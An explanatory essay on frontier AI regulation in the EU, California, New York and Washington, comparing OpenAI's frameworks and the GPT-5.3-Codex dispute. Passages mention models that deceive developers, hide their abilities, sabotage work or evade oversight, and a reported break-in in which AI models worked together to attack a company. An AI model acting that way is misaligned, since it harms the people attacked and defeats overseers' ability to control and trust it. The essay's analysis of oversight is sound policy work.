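The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. To show that they comply, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act by other means.

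METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, shows what following the Code might involve. The developer defines tiers of risk for each kind of harm, including at least one that its current models have not reached, and estimates when its models will reach the higher tiers. It assigns responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking each risk. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it considers the risk acceptable. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations.

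Under the template, staff also run lighter tests at set points during development, such as at each doubling of effective compute or before a new team gets access to the model. The Code lets each company choose and justify these points. If Alder's developer had chosen "before a new team gets access", it would have had to test the model before internal use spread.

The Commission's AI Office sees much more than the public does. A company that has signed the Code gives the office its framework and a report on each covered model, including its reasons for accepting the risk. The company publishes only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework, which implies that a fuller version exists. That version may identify who approves a release and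 by when, which the AI Office could read but customers could not.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. An official who doubted that Alder was below its capability threshold could ask for the test records.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
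|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public: how the company sets and assesses thresholds, without scores | Regulator: risk tiers and the points at which staff run tests. Public: a summary |
| Who is told | State: critical incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | Regulator: serious incidents and a report on each covered model |
| Who decides | Public: internal governance practices, without names | Regulator: how the company divides responsibility for risk. Public: a summary |
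| Decision rule | Public: how the company reviews results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Regulator: the criteria for acceptable risk and the reasons for accepting it. Public: a summary |
| Deadline | None for the decision; usually 15 days to report an incident | None for the decision; 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm |
| Appeal or override | No route for contesting a decision, apart from the reporting channel for staff | No set route for contesting a decision |
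| Who can check | The attorney general, by investigating and suing | The Commission, and in many cases outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither law sets a deadline for deciding what to do about a dangerous result or requires a way to contest the decision. A developer could comply with both laws and still let its chief executive overrule the safety committee without leaving a public record.

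### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York and California both require developers to publish a safety framework, a summary of their test results, and an account of each model's capabilities and risks. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

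The new office may matter more than the higher penalty. Its officials could compare every developer's framework and ask why OpenAI identifies who makes its final decisions and Google DeepMind does not. They can also ask before a launch, whereas a lawsuit usually comes only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory annual independent audits from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. They will be more useful if the auditor can read committee minutes and test settings, which would let her check a decision, because she would learn little from published documents that a customer could not.

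Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who checks AI developers. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and originally offered certified companies some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection would have encouraged companies to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help outsiders find out who had audited Alder and whether anyone had complained about that auditor, but not whether the auditor was competent.

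Other states have begun to test similar ideas. Virginia ordered a study of licensed private verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom has spent two years developing the model and promotes it, so its claim that opinion is converging on independent verification deserves some caution.

### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

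SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework. This gives the developer a reason to keep its promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. Its older *Preparedness Framework* remains in force as a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one and points out that the penalties apply to the weaker text.

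| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halt further development of a model with Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties when it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
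| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes recommendations on thresholds and safeguards | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Internal deployment | Covers some models that only staff use | Covers external deployment and, "in some cases", internal risks from models that evade oversight |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
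| Legal status | Voluntary | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 |

The most serious difference is on stopping. The new document describes its top tier for cyber risk in almost the same words as the older framework's Critical level, so Astra would apparently belong in that tier. But the new document ties no rule to the tier, and requires only that the developer not deploy a model with unacceptable risk.

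OpenAI does not state that development must stop when the remaining risk is unacceptable. A lawyer could argue that it implies this by writing that when the remaining risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". But a court might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule it had only implied.

The critics have a good point about outside testing, but they slightly overstate the contrast with the older promise, which also has conditions. The new wording is also weaker than the Code of Practice it is meant to satisfy. The Code generally requires outside evaluations, except for models at least as safe as existing ones and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI's full framework for the Commission may contain a firmer commitment, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

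The coalition is right that the new document does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The document does still mention the group. OpenAI's written reasons for accepting a risk are "informed by recommendations" from the group and from outside experts, "as available and appropriate". It isn't clear whether that last phrase applies only to the experts. If it also applies to the group, consulting the group is optional.

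The internal deployment clause in OpenAI's document seems narrower than SB 53. The law requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model getting round oversight. That example is the only internal risk OpenAI's document clearly covers, and then only "in some cases". An employee using Alder internally to attack a power company would be a different internal risk.

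The new framework is broader in some ways, though, because it applies to much smaller disasters and also covers "harmful manipulation", such as covert campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", however. The description "watered-down" fits the framework's promises about decisions better than the range of harms it covers.

OpenAI says the new document meets "baseline legal requirements", while the older one describes practices that go beyond the law and can change with the science. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also keeps its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy.

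Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal document can reasonably be defended, because companies would probably delete their ambitious promises if they could be penalised for breaking them. But anyone who makes this defence also concedes the critics' main point, that an outsider should place less weight on a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, because the company has shown which commitments it was willing to be fined for breaking.

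The older framework may still have some legal force because SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely told the public that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed a model, the statement could break the law regardless of which document required the review. This ban applies only to statements, so saying nothing would be safer for the company.

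The *Frontier Governance Framework* also shows how a developer can satisfy a duty to "describe" a procedure while keeping the procedure private. OpenAI discloses that it has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff classify an incident, judge its severity and notify the right teams, but it does not publish the plan. The framework's section on who is responsible for managing risk names OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe, and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details about deployment decisions.

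OpenAI promises to assess the new framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates the laws took effect, so the first assessment for California is due by January 2027. It has not promised to publish the results. If it finds that it failed to follow the framework, it commits to a plan to correct the failure, but only in connection with the European Code.

### Did releasing GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

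In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release broke SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. The dispute predates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and both sides argued about the wording of the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first model launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

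The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High, that High models need these safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

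OpenAI had applied other protections. Its *Cyber Safety* page for developers explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitored its use for signs of attacks, and sent high-risk requests to an older model with weaker cyber skills. These measures protect against customers who misuse the model, but they do much less about a model that misleads the company's own staff, which was the danger in dispute.

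OpenAI's reading of the rule makes sense as safety policy, because a model that can write an attack but cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control than one that can do both. OpenAI may have meant the rule that way from the start. But a condition that decides whether a safeguard is compulsory should appear plainly in the rule. OpenAI tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model, so the public learned of the interpretation only when OpenAI released the model on that basis.

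The state could investigate how OpenAI had interpreted the rule earlier. If emails from 2025 showed staff applying the autonomy condition before there was a launch to defend, OpenAI's account would be much more convincing. If the condition first appeared in a draft of the safety report a week before release, the Midas Project's case would be stronger. An outsider with only the published texts can judge which reading is more natural but can't tell which one the company had been using.

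California has taken no known action over the release. This does not clear OpenAI, because the attorney general may be investigating privately, may think the claim is too weak to win, or may prefer a case in which someone was harmed. His lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may at least show how a court interprets OpenAI's policies.

The break-in had already revived the earlier argument by July, when Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the required misalignment safeguards in place. The models involved had worked together to attack another company, so it was harder to say they lacked autonomy. But they were not GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour does not settle whether OpenAI was right about that model in February.

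### Enforcing an ambiguous promise

A company that writes an unclear rule can choose the less demanding interpretation when a launch is at stake. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The law also excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could say that it believed its interpretation in good faith. Its admission that the text was ambiguous might help, since two interpretations of an ambiguous rule can both be reasonable.

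The good-faith exception does not cover breaking the framework itself. A prosecutor could therefore ignore OpenAI's statements and argue only about its actions, but she would still have to persuade a judge that her reading of the safeguard was correct.

The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a missing safeguard would delay Alder by a month and cost its developer $50 million in sales. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of discovering the breach and suing, and a 50% chance of winning because the rule is unclear. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of skipping the safeguard is:

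0.20 × 0.50 × $1 million = $100,000

A clear rule that raised the state's chance of winning to 90% would increase the expected cost to only $180,000. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. With the same chances, the expected cost would be $60 million under the unclear rule and $108 million under the clear one. All these figures are invented except the legal maximums. A real breach might count as several violations, and companies also fear bad publicity and other lawsuits. Still, California's penalty is too small for clearer wording alone to change many launch decisions.

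The *Frontier Governance Framework* has since made the original accusation harder to bring because it does not specifically require misalignment safeguards at the cyber tier that corresponds to High. If OpenAI released a similar model today without those safeguards, the state would have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable or that OpenAI had misled the public. OpenAI may not have intended this, but the law allowed it to replace a disputed promise with a vaguer one, and requires only that it publish material changes and a justification within 30 days.

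A legislature could remove most of this incentive by requiring every framework to identify the final decision-maker, set a deadline and list the safeguards that become compulsory at each threshold. A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk by leaving these details out. It could still choose a generous deadline, but readers would see how long it was.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

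Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing. An independent committee of its board will receive reports from both and make sure somebody fixes the problems they find.

The board committee is the most useful addition for someone concerned with escalation, particularly at Google, because Google DeepMind's framework names no such committee. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. A company might satisfy the accord with an auditor who only reads a policy, or with one who examines the settings history of every test.

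The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Until then, a company that drops its auditor breaks its promise to the president and the public but faces no penalty under the accord.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law that would replace or reinforce the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent organisations to oversee frontier models. An organisation that found a serious breach or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

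This would give outsiders a way to override the developer. If Alder's launch team explained away the score of 14, somebody outside the company could take the matter to a judge. But the proposal's sponsors released it as a discussion draft to invite comments. The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, is still a bill, so nobody can rely on either to stop a release.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power such a law should give the government. According to Fathom's June comparison of their proposals, Anthropic would let the government block or deter a release that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. But OpenAI's blueprint proposed writing parts of the state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology reports.

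Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to lawmakers in October, contained a narrow power to block. The government could use it only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A score of 14 would almost certainly fall short. A model with that score could help attackers, but nobody can call an attack imminent before the model has been released.

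### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
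- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to improve its successors.
- The government could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The last of these would be much easier to apply to Alder than the imminent-risk test in the October draft, because a regulator would have to show only that the model had passed the limit without adequate safeguards. The waiting period would also create a kind of deadline that no current law contains, although it would set only the earliest date for using a model, not a date by which a decision about it must be made.

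Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The original version of SB 813, by contrast, would have given certified companies some protection in court. Continued liability gives a developer a reason to look for risks that the rules don't cover. If Alder passed every official test but its developer privately knew of a flaw, the test results would not necessarily protect the developer from a lawsuit.

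The outline is not a bill, and much of it depends on limits that nobody has set yet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics want far more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

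Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have called for action, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. A customer signing a contract in December 2026 should assume that she will have only the state laws and the EU's Act to rely on for some time.

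### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed people's abilities. Developers would agree on shared safety standards, and each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each set capability threshold.

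This would apply to every developer, but it resembles OpenAI's September proposal that OpenAI should have to produce safety documentation before continuing a large training run. A shared threshold would also weaken the argument that a careful company must lower its standards because a rival has done so. However, as InfoCom noted, OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. If the company judged whether its own demonstration was sufficient, outsiders would still be relying on its private decision.

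OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is useful because a company can calculate it throughout training, long before a model is ready for a simulated break-in. But two developers who test on different texts will get different scores, so a threshold would mean little unless everyone used the same texts and method.

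Perplexity can also miss the improvements that matter most. Suppose Alder's developer teaches it to reason through a problem in more steps, and it then completes 14 break-ins instead of 8. Its perplexity might hardly change, and a rule based on perplexity alone would not require anyone to look at the model again. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both problems, and the company proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

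OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores over time to help the industry agree on a common measure. The scores come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. To enforce a limit based on such scores, a regulator would need a test it could run itself.
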